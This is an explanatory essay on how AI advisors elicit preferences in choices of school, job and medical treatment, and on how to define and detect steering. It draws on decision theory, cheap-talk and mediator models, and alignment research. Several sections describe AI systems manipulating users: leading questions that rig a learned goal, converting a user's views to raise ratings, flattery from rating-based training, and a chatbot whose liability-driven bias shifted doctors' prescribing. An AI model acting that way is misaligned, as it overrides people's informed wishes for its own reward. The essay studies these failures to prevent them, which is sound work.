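# How AI Advisors Should Ask What People Want in Choices of School, Job and Treatment, and How to Keep Them from Steering

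## What AI advisors do in choices of school, job and treatment

An AI advisor is a system that learns what someone wants and recommends an option, but leaves the choice to that person. Most people use a general chatbot for this, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, but there are also specialised advisors, such as the one China's education ministry runs for university applicants. To recommend a suitable option, the system first has to find out what the person wants. Researchers call this preference elicitation, and it includes asking people directly, offering them choices and watching how they behave. It can go wrong because people misstate their wishes, or because the advisor changes those wishes while asking and advising.

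In EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 American students, 46% had used AI tools in their search, up from 26% in spring 2025, and 18% had dropped a college because of something they found with the tools. EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) found that 57% of parents had used AI to evaluate and compare colleges. EAB sells enrolment services to colleges, so it has some reason to make the trend look large. But Seith's *How AI is influencing students’ university decisions* (2026) also reported that AI had influenced nearly a quarter of international school students' university decisions, and Zhang's *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (2026) reported that a market researcher expected more than 92 million people in China to use AI application tools this year.

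Stoller (2026), in *Job seekers are asking ChatGPT what it's really like to work*, reported the job site Indeed's figure that about 70% of job seekers use generative AI to research employers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found in a population survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026 that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose. Of all adults, 22% used them for information about treatments and 15% for help deciding whether to see a doctor. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people a day worldwide who use ChatGPT for health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Health and careers together made up 53% of the requests for personal guidance in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

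There is less evidence on whether people act on AI advice than on whether they use AI to look things up. In a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked with an AI system for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites that result alongside a more reassuring finding that few people adopted moral advice when experimenters gave bad justifications for it. Job seekers also seem cautious. HR Dive's *PerceptionX finds AI reshaping hiring decisions* (2026) reports that 54% of candidates asked AI whether a company was worth pursuing, but only 5% took its answers at face value, though this is a weak source because it is a vendor's press release.

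### The steps of advice

Mira, a fictional applicant, has to choose among three schools called North, Middle and South, and she has wishes about them. An AI advisor asks her questions, infers from her answers which school she would prefer and how strongly, and recommends a course of action. Mira may then follow the recommendation, adapt it or ignore it.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Mira may say she wants a school close to home, meaning within an hour, and the advisor may take her to mean within walking distance. Her wish was clear and she answered honestly, but the advisor misunderstood her, so its recommendation will be wrong no matter how good its information about schools is.

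Some tools ask little about what people want. On the Chinese ministry's system, as Zhang describes it, a candidate enters details such as elective subjects and exam ranking and receives recommendations. Those two details mainly affect which universities would admit the candidate. If two candidates had the same subjects and ranking, but one wanted to stay near family and the other was eager to leave, the system would need more information to advise them differently.

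With a chatbot, the steps also repeat. Mira reads a recommendation, objects to it, answers another question and gets a revised recommendation. By the third round, her wishes may have changed, perhaps partly because of what the advisor said. This makes a conversation harder to study than a form, since usually nobody has recorded what Mira wanted before it began.

### Mira's values

Mira values North at 100, Middle at 80 and South at 30. Economists call such numbers utilities, and they represent how much a person wants each outcome. Utilities show the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Mira loses 20 if she gets Middle instead of North, but 50 if she gets South instead of Middle.

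The gaps matter when chance is involved. Suppose Mira can either have Middle for certain or toss a coin for North or South. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 to her on average (its expected utility), and Middle is worth 80, so she should take Middle. If *p* is the chance of getting North, the gamble matches Middle when 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 80, so she should prefer the gamble only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

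Another applicant might rank the schools in the same order but value Middle at only 40. For this applicant, the coin toss, at 65, is much better than Middle, and even a 15% chance of North would justify the gamble. An advisor that knows only the ranking can't tell these two applicants apart, even though good advice for one would be bad for the other whenever North is uncertain.

Because the scale is arbitrary, doubling all of Mira's numbers or adding ten to each would change none of her decisions, and her 100 for North doesn't show whether she wants it more than another applicant does. Hardly anyone has such numbers in mind, but the example uses them so that we can measure an advisor's errors.

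### Schools, jobs and treatments

In many public school systems, a central office allocates the places. Each applicant submits a rank-order list, which names schools from best to worst, and the office combines the lists with the schools' priorities (exam scores, say, or distance from home) by a fixed procedure called the allocation rule. Mira's place then depends on her list, everyone else's lists and the details of the rule. New York City's public high schools and Chinese universities both admit students through centrally submitted lists. Students applying to American colleges mostly apply to each one separately and choose among the offers they get, so the teenagers in EAB's survey face something closer to a job search.

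In most job searches, no central office collects everyone's preferences, though new doctors in the United States get their first hospital posts through a central match. Other candidates apply to each employer separately, receive offers at different times with different deadlines, and may have to answer their second choice before hearing from their first. Employers can also bargain, and they care what AI advisors tell people about them. Stoller reports that when job seekers ask chatbots about a company's culture, roughly 40% of the cited sources come from Indeed and the employer-review site Glassdoor. An advisor at Glassdoor now recommends that employers ask chatbots about themselves, work back from any problems they find, and publish answers to candidates' questions on social media and review sites. A candidate's AI advisor may therefore draw on material that an employer wrote with chatbots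 in mind.

Patients usually don't compete with one another for treatment, though donor organs are an exception. But the people who supply or pay for the treatment may have interests of their own. A clinician may earn more from one procedure than another, an insurer may prefer the cheaper one, and a hospital that has bought a scanner may want to use it. Economists class medical care as a credence good, meaning that buyers rely on the seller to tell them what they need and often can't judge, even afterwards, whether the seller was right. An independent advisor ought to help by narrowing the gap in knowledge between patient and doctor.

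Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave a random half of certain doctors' patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, in a study of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The chatbot's advice leaned toward tests and away from medication. It attached cautions to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Among patients with access, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

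Those figures are averages over everyone who had access to the chatbot, but only 17% used it. Among users, Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 points and testing rose by 16 points, which are very large effects for one conversation in a waiting period. The changes came mainly from doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's leaning toward tests and away from drugs to its developers' fear of liability. A developer can be sued over a bad drug recommendation, whereas the patient and the health system pay for a needless test. The chatbot therefore reduced the doctor's control over the decision and brought in its developer's interests.

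### What Mira tells the advisor and what she submits

Mira states her preferences twice, first to the advisor in conversation and later in a rank-order list she submits to the school office. The two statements serve different purposes, which is easy to miss if the advisor drafts the list for her. To help her, the advisor needs to know how much she actually values each school, which is 100 for North, 80 for Middle and 30 for South. The school office uses everyone's lists to allocate places, and under some allocation rules a truthful list can get her a worse place than a strategic one. Mira may therefore be entirely honest with the advisor and still reasonably submit a list that differs from her true order of preference.

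Mira can lose out if she is as tactical with the advisor as she is with her list. Suppose she believes she can't get into North and tells the advisor that Middle is her favourite. The advisor may have admissions data that put her chances at North rather high, but it has no reason to mention them because, as far as it can infer, she prefers Middle. She puts Middle first, gets in, and never learns that she has lost 20.

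Job seekers, too, may have good reason not to tell an employer the lowest salary they would accept, or that they would rather work for a competitor. They have no reason to hide either from an advisor that serves only them. Patients who talk to a chatbot and then to a doctor may not tell both the same things. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 26% of Americans who use chatbots for health would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Yet 18% of all adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Patients may well tell a chatbot less than they tell the doctor on some subjects and more on others. Talking to the chatbot can also change what they then tell the doctor. In the Chinese hospital, doctors found that patients with chatbot access described their symptoms more clearly, though they also complied less.

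A mistake in what Mira tells the advisor is hard to notice. Suppose a careless answer about travel leads the advisor to put South above Middle, and she submits North, South, Middle. If North admits her, the mistake has no effect and she never finds out about it. If North turns her down while the other two have room, she goes to South, which is worth 30 to her, instead of Middle, which is worth 80. The advisor's reasoning would look sound because every step after the careless answer is consistent with it. Mira could catch the mistake by comparing the draft list with her own wishes, but only until the deadline.

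After the deadline, a mistake in the submitted list is usually permanent. Once the office has allocated the places, Mira could get the seat at North only if the office took it from an applicant who had followed the rules. Later rounds, where they exist, mostly offer leftover places. Similarly, an employer she turns down hires another candidate, and if she has resigned from her old job, that may be gone too. A patient can stop taking a tablet but can't undo an operation, and even doing nothing can be harmful if the illness advances in the meantime. Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI health information had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them, an estimated 14 million American adults within 30 days. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but the patients couldn't know for certain which ones.

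### Misreports and steering

A misreport is a report that differs from what the person wants. The word implies no blame. Mira misreports strategically if she prefers North but tells the advisor that Middle is her favourite because she has given up on getting into North. She misreports by mistake if she misreads a question or enters two schools in the wrong order. She can make either kind of misreport to the advisor or to the school office.

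Steering means changing what a person wants or chooses in a way that serves something other than their informed wishes. Much influence isn't steering. If the advisor tells Mira, who cares about music, that North has closed its music department, and she lowers her score for North to 60, the advisor has changed her preferences by giving her a fact she would want to have. But if the advisor dwells on the long bus ride to North and omits the equally long one to Middle because Middle pays for referrals, it has steered her, even though everything it said was true.

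The hospital chatbot is a harder case because no seller of tests had paid for its advice to lean one way. The advice may have suited patients who dread side effects but left those who wanted quick relief without it. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better or worse off on balance. Prescriptions fell in categories where other researchers have documented overuse, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been appropriate care. To decide whether the chatbot steered these patients, one would have to know what each would have chosen with the same facts and neutral advice.

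## Deciding what will count as steering

A designer has to decide what counts as neutral advice before building an advisor, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the advisor with. People often have no settled preference, and when they do have one, good information ought to be able to change it, so the simplest rule, leaving preferences as they were, is inadequate.

### Preferences that form during questioning

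Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if people form it when they are asked about it, so that it depends partly on how they are asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. Another offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the second bet higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the first.

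The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result but kept finding it. Later experimenters made the reversals disappear, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Mira will rank her schools only once, and nobody will penalise her for contradicting herself.

Slovic also reports an example that doesn't involve gambling, a choice between two road-safety programmes. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. People seem to rely on whatever matters most when they choose, but weigh one thing against another when they fill in a figure. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences whenever a choice is important, complex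 and perhaps unfamiliar, and he lists jobs, careers and surgical treatments as examples.

This doesn't make preferences arbitrary. When the prizes in such bets were dinners or cinema passes instead of money, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) describes people as constructing specific preferences from more basic values. Mira may have no view of North, but she cares about music, her friends and the length of the bus ride. A preference she forms during a conversation can fit those values well or badly, so an advisor can still be right or wrong about what she wants.

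Information can also change a firm preference. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, which describes a study of patients with advanced cancer, notes that people who learn more are far more likely to move from aggressive treatment toward comfort care than the reverse. An advisor forbidden to change preferences would have to keep such patients ignorant. But a hospital that wanted to save money could also push patients toward comfort care, so the direction of a change doesn't show whether anyone steered it.

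### Three baselines for Mira

Suppose Mira has never heard of North. She knows Middle, where most of her friends are going, and she knows South. If she had the facts, she would value all three schools as before.

Without advice, Mira would list Middle and then South. Researchers can measure this baseline by withholding the advisor from a random half of applicants, much as the Chinese hospital study did with its chatbot. But an advisor that tells Mira about North and one that talks her into South for a fee both move her away from the baseline, so the comparison can't distinguish them. The baseline is also vague, because without this advisor she might ask a friend, a rival chatbot or nobody. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for social media, where having no recommender could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a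 competitor's or no platform at all.

Mira would put North first if she were fully informed. With that choice as the standard, the advisor may tell her about North but may not talk her into South, as the definition of steering requires. But nobody can observe what she would choose if fully informed, and her choice may depend on the order in which she learns the same facts. She may prefer North if she hears about its orchestra first, and Middle if she first hears about the friends she would leave behind. A designer who feels sure of what an informed Mira would want may also be tempted to let the advisor press her until she agrees.

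The third baseline is what Mira endorses after learning how the advisor influenced her. The advisor might show her that it spent three sentences on North's orchestra and one on the journey, and ask whether she is content with that. This doesn't require guessing about a hypothetical person, and it might expose the trick with the bus ride. But if the advisor never mentions North, Mira has nothing to object to unless the disclosure also covers what the advisor left out. The influence has also partly shaped Mira by the time she answers. After a term at North, with new friends, she would probably approve of having gone there, and she might well have approved of Middle if the advisor had tricked her into choosing it.

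### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices make it even harder to say what an informed person would want. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. To work out an option's expected utility, they would have to put a value on each outcome. Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she can't know what it is like, or whether it will delight or frighten her, so she can't put a value on seeing it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. Parenthood is often personally transformative as well, meaning that it may change the person's core preferences.

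Several philosophers argue that people know more beforehand than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that such a person may already have been through the transformation. That answer protects her argument but means it applies to fewer people. Kind holds that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening's babysitting. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that partial knowledge from similar experiences is often enough to judge how likely one is to find the new one desirable.

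Other people's reports might help too, and an AI advisor can draw on thousands of them. But Moss, defending Paul, points out that the overall rate in such reports may not apply to a particular person. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of describing childbirth that way. An advisor can reduce this problem by breaking reports down by group, though it may not know which differences between people matter.

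Two further replies concern the change in preferences. Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices where the act of choosing itself transforms the person, and suggests that the first kind poses no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary, Pettigrew proposes treating the decision as a social dilemma between present and future selves and seeking the most value for all of them. This approach requires someone to decide how much each self counts.

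The replies about knowledge seem strong enough for schools and most jobs. Mira has been to school before, and she can visit North and talk to its pupils. The replies are much weaker for an operation that gives a deaf person hearing, since the patient may have had no similar experience. The change in preferences is a problem even for Mira, because knowing that she would later be glad she went to North doesn't settle whether she should go if she objects now.

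### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes part of this problem mathematically. It considers an AI system that acts while still learning its goal, and so may gain by influencing what it learns. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by one point under either goal, because 9 is still more than 1.

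Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the learner's actions can't change what it expects to conclude. In Mira's case, let *P*(*a* | *q*) be the chance of answer *a* to question *q*, and let *m*(*a*) be the probability the advisor assigns, after that answer, to her preferring Middle to North. The process is unriggable if the sum of *P*(*a* | *q*) × *m*(*a*) over all answers is the same for every question the advisor could ask.

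Suppose the advisor starts with a 0.5 probability that an applicant prefers Middle to North. A neutral question is equally likely to get the answer "Middle", which raises the estimate to 0.9, or "North", which lowers it to 0.1. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so on average the question doesn't change it. Suppose the advisor instead asks, "Most families like a school close to home, so Middle would suit you better, wouldn't it?" and seven applicants in eight agree. If it updates on their answers as before, the expected estimate is 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. An advisor rewarded for getting people their stated favourite would gain by asking the leading question if Middle were easier to get into.

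The advisor may have misread the answers. Suppose everyone who prefers Middle agrees with the leading question, but so do three-quarters of those who prefer North. Agreement should raise the estimate only to 4/7, or about 0.57, and disagreement should lower it to 0. Mira has a 7/8 chance of agreeing, so the expected estimate is 7/8 × 4/7 = 0.5 again. But if she had no preference between the schools until the advisor asked, the question may have made her 80% likely to prefer Middle. The estimate of 0.8 is then accurate, but the advisor has still rigged it, and better statistics won't fix that.

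A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't alter. Questions can then reveal the goal but not change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that aims to win and will be assigned white or black by a coin toss. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to making its opponent win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but the program can now reach its goal much more easily, by losing on purpose. Similarly, an advisor that recorded the opposite of every applicant's answer could keep its average estimate at 0.5 while being wrong about most applicants.

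The learner may also avoid asking. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the program learned to ask neither and went straight to the banker's money. It scored this at 4.9, though by the correct goal it was worth −0.1. An advisor could have a similar reason not to ask Mira about a wish that would be hard to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues propose aiming for the goal that people would have stated if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still influence what people say, but it gains nothing by doing so. For Mira, the target could be the answers she would have given to a neutral questionnaire before she met the advisor. Since she has never heard of North, somebody would have to decide how the questionnaire should describe it.

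### Eight standards and their failures

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose evaluation should count when a system can change the person doing the evaluating. In one of their examples, Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 but would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. For a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them, converting him loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and comes out ahead from the third. The system therefore converts him whenever it can plan more than two steps ahead.

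They compare eight standards for such a system:

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path |
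| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The version the designer considers correct | Needs a contestable value judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves only inaction |

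The natural shifts reward roughly corresponds to Mira's choice without advice, the privileged reward to her informed choice, and the final reward to her later endorsement, though without the disclosure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny models, which show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. They also compare the final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of finished answers. This similarity could help explain why chatbots flatter. A designer who builds on such a chatbot without choosing a standard may therefore get something close to the final reward.

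ParetoUD requires that every version of the person would find the system at least as good as having no system, and then rules out any policy that another permitted policy improves on. Suppose Mira values Middle at 80 and South at 30, whether or not she visits North. She values North at 40 when she first hears of it, because her friends will be at Middle, but would value it at 100 after a visit. Recommending North first fails the test, because she could end up at North, which she first valued at 40, instead of Middle at 80. Adding North below Middle passes if the longer list doesn't hurt her chances at the other two schools, since she would prefer North to South both before and after a visit. This advice is safe and useful, but if the visit would have shown her what she really cares about, she may end up at Middle when North would have been better for her by 20.

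### Criteria for manipulation

A designer could instead try to prohibit only manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It might never act on the incentive, though, and it might influence people without one.

An AI system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of steering that left it out would also cover a system that did something harmful once by accident. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the designers' aims, or from effects they could have foreseen, as in the law of negligence.

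Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if people know about it and agree, and coercion if they know but don't agree. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds its definition around covertness, requiring that the system's objective be hidden from the user. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful proxy but warn that relying on it can backfire. An advisor could tell Mira that Middle pays it for referrals and still mislead her about the bus ride.

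Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying it again requires choosing a baseline and deciding which changes are bad.

The hospital chatbot meets these criteria only in part. Its developers may have had an incentive, if Chen and colleagues are right about the fear of liability, and patients probably didn't know which choices its advice favored. But nobody has shown that the chatbot planned anything, and the harm is uncertain. Intent seems the easiest criterion to drop for an advisor, because a leading question harms Mira just as much when nobody planned it. Incentives are still worth examining because they suggest where to look for steering.

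### A working standard

A designer can combine the baselines so that each covers some of the others' failures. Before training begins, people with no stake in the outcome write a reference procedure with a fact sheet on every option, including North, and a few neutral questions. The advisor counts as steering if it leads people to choose differently from similar people under the reference procedure, and no true and relevant fact explains the difference.

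Suppose 50% of applicants prefer Middle after the reference procedure, and 80% do after talking to the advisor. If the designer has set a margin of five percentage points, the advisor has failed unless there is a good explanation. Perhaps it told applicants that North was closing its music department. The designer then checks that this is true, adds it to the fact sheet and repeats the comparison. The advisor was informing people if the reference figure rises to about 80%, and steering them if it stays near 50%.

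The designer should make the comparison separately for applicants with different basic values. Otherwise, an advisor could push music lovers toward Middle and everyone else toward North without changing the overall figure.

Before the deadline, each applicant should also see the fact sheet, what the advisor stressed or left out, and who gains from the choice, and then be able to choose again. If many people change their minds, that counts against the advisor, but the advisor isn't cleared if few do, because the steering itself may have led them to approve of their choices.

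The reference procedure will shape preferences too, so there should be more than one version. If 45% prefer Middle under one version and 55% under another, a figure between those two is not evidence of steering. If Mira's ranking changes between versions, the advisor should tell her that her preference is unsettled and help her work out why. For an operation that patients can't imagine, the fact sheet should give reports from earlier patients, including those who regret it, broken down by group.

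The five-point margin is a judgement, and testing a stricter one requires more applicants. With random assignment, a test with 100 applicants in each group would nearly always detect a gap of 30 points, but an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap would require about 1,600 in each group.

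## Giving people reason to tell the advisor the truth

An advisor that doesn't steer people can still recommend the wrong option if they mislead it. Whether they have reason to mislead it depends largely on who receives their answers. Mira gains nothing by misleading an advisor that works only for her, but she may gain a good deal if her answers reach someone who decides what she gets and whose interests differ from hers.

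Suppose a health insurer gives its members an assistant that asks about their symptoms and decides how much treatment to cover. A member who expects it to restrict care has reason to describe moderate pain as severe. If an employer offers its staff a career tool and lets recruiters see the answers, someone who is wondering whether to leave would be unwise to say so, though a career advisor needs to know it. A school that wants to fill its places may favour applicants who seem likely to enrol. If North's chatbot reports how keen each applicant sounds, Mira should tell it that North is her first choice, and so should an applicant who would much rather go to Middle.

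Since every applicant has the same reason to say this, North learns nothing from hearing it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a game theory course at MIT, notes that no message can be informative if the speaker wants the same decision whatever the truth is. The insurer's assistant has better prospects. Patients may want somewhat more treatment than the insurer would choose, but few want as much as possible, because treatment takes time and can hurt. Since their interests partly match the insurer's, the insurer can believe some of what they say.

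### How much people can say when interests differ

Economists call communication cheap talk if people can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such talk can convey when one party has the information and the other makes the decision. Suppose a patient with back pain needs between 0 and 20 sessions of physiotherapy, with every amount equally likely. Call the need θ, on a scale where 1 stands for 20 sessions. The patient knows θ and sends a message to the insurer's assistant, which then grants an amount *a*. The assistant wants *a* to equal θ, and its loss is (θ − *a*)². The patient wants a little more, θ + *b*, and loses (θ + *b* − *a*)². Both know *b*, the gap between their interests.

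Suppose *b* = 0.1, or two sessions. If the assistant took every request at face value, a patient who needed six sessions would ask for eight. If the assistant learned to subtract two, the patient would ask for ten. Exact numbers therefore can't keep their meaning, but rough statements such as "my need is low" or "my need is high" can.

To see which rough statements hold up, divide the scale into groups, and let *x*, *y* and *z* be three neighbouring boundaries. When a patient reports being between *x* and *y*, the assistant grants the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2. When a patient reports being between *y* and *z*, it grants (*y* + *z*)/2. A patient exactly at *y* must find these two amounts equally good, since otherwise some patients near the boundary would gain by reporting the wrong group. That patient's ideal amount, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

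*y* + *b* = ½ [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2]

Rearranging gives *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*, so each group has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest group has width *w*, the widths of *N* groups add up to

*w* + (*w* + 4*b*) + … + (*w* + 4(*N* − 1)*b*) = *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*.

The groups must cover the whole scale, so this total equals 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* groups are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

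With *b* = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two groups and 1.2 for three, so patients' reports can separate them into two groups at most. Solving 2*w* + 0.4 = 1 puts the cut at 0.3, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure for this case. Patients who need fewer than six sessions say their need is low and get three. Everyone else says it is high and gets 13. A patient who needs five sessions would like seven. Three is closer to seven than 13 is, so that patient has no reason to exaggerate.

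With *b* = 0.25, or five sessions, the expression for two groups equals 1, and the lower group shrinks to nothing. A patient who needs no treatment would like five sessions, so they find ten as good as none. Anyone with a greater need prefers ten to none. The assistant therefore can't learn anything from what patients say, and it grants everyone ten sessions. The same is true of any larger gap.

| Gap *b* | Gap in sessions | Most groups possible | Reduction in the variance of the assistant's error |
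|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 5 or more | 1 | 0% |

Patients lose from this too. With a gap of two sessions, the squared difference between what they want and what they get would average 4 if every patient told the exact truth and the assistant believed them. With two groups, it averages about 16. But wanting the better result isn't enough to achieve it, because each patient would gain by exaggerating to an assistant that believed everyone.

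These figures are the most that patients can convey by talking to the assistant. Patients can convey less, because if the assistant ignores every message, they have no reason to make their messages meaningful. The model also assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them, which is probably too harsh, and that they know the size of the gap, which most patients would have to guess.

An insurer that can't remove the gap may as well ask patients to choose between "low" and "high", since a scale from 0 to 100 would add only false precision. Comparisons might also help. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer wouldn't believe praise of both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer which one is raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because a seller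 who earns the same either way has no reason to tell the truth either. A patient who would exaggerate both a bad back and a bad knee does have a reason to be truthful about which is worse, if the insurer will treat that one first.

Blume and colleagues found that garbling a few messages can also help. With *b* = 0.1, replacing one message in 126 with a random one makes three groups possible. Because a very low report may be an error, the assistant grants a bit more than the report alone would justify, which makes it easier for patients with little need to be honest. But this reduces the assistant's average loss by less than 3%, which hardly justifies corrupting patients' answers on purpose.

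### The advisor as a mediator

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a mediator who hears from each person in confidence and then recommends an action to each. Such a plan is stable only if people find it best to report honestly, expecting others to do the same, and then to follow the recommendation. Myerson calls following it obedience, though nobody is giving orders. For people to follow the advice, it must serve their own interests given everything they know, including what they can work out from the advice itself.

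Suppose Mira can either take Middle for certain or try for North, and will end up at South if North turns her down. The advisor knows whether her chance at North is 90% or 60%, while she knows only that the two are equally likely. Trying for North is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93 to her at 90% and 72 at 60%, while Middle is worth 80. An advisor on her side recommends North at 90% and Middle at 60%, and she gets 86.5 on average if she follows the advice.

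If Mira tells the advisor that Middle is worth only 50 to her, it will recommend North every time, since even 72 is more than 50. She then learns nothing about her chances from its advice. Even if she ignores it, she can do no better than try for North, which is worth 82.5 on average, 4 less than she would have got by telling the truth. If she is honest but the advisor recommends Middle whatever her chances are, she again learns nothing, and she should ignore the advice because 82.5 is more than 80. This advisor fails the obedience condition, and once Mira realizes what it is doing, she also has no reason to answer its questions carefully.

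People can lie in any round of a conversation. Myerson extended the theory to multiple rounds in *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986). As *Information design in multistage games* (2023) restates the result, players report their private information to a mediator, who recommends actions, and they tell the truth and follow the recommendations as long as they have done so in the past. Answering honestly must still be in Mira's interest in the fourth round, when she has seen three recommendations and has some idea of how the advisor reacts to her answers.

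Mediating between two sides who want different things is harder. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with each value equally likely. If the mediator recommended a sale whenever the buyer's stated value was higher, at the price halfway between the two stated values, a seller who values the object at $0 would make $30 on average by admitting it and $45 by claiming $80. Myerson's solution gives a better price to a trader who admits to being eager when the other does not, but lets the sale in such cases go ahead only five times in six. The eager seller then makes $33.33 on average whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. As a result, one time in 12, a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen. An AI tool that settled salaries between candidates and employers would face the same problem, and would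 have to let some worthwhile jobs go unfilled to keep candidates honest about the lowest pay they would accept.

The plan also depends on secrecy. If the seller found out that the buyer had admitted to valuing the object at $100, the seller could claim $80 and bring in about $67 on average instead of $50. A leak therefore harms the person whose answer got out and gives the other side a reason to lie.

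Myerson also sets out the revelation principle. If rational people would reach some outcome in an institution by lying and disobeying, a trustworthy mediator can reach the same outcome with everyone honest and obedient. The mediator works out what lies each person would have told and, in effect, tells those lies for them. An advisor does something similar when it hears Mira's true ranking and drafts a tactical list for her, so she doesn't need to be tactical with the advisor. But the principle assumes a trustworthy mediator, and users of an insurer's or employer's tool can't take that for granted.

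### What people hide and adjust

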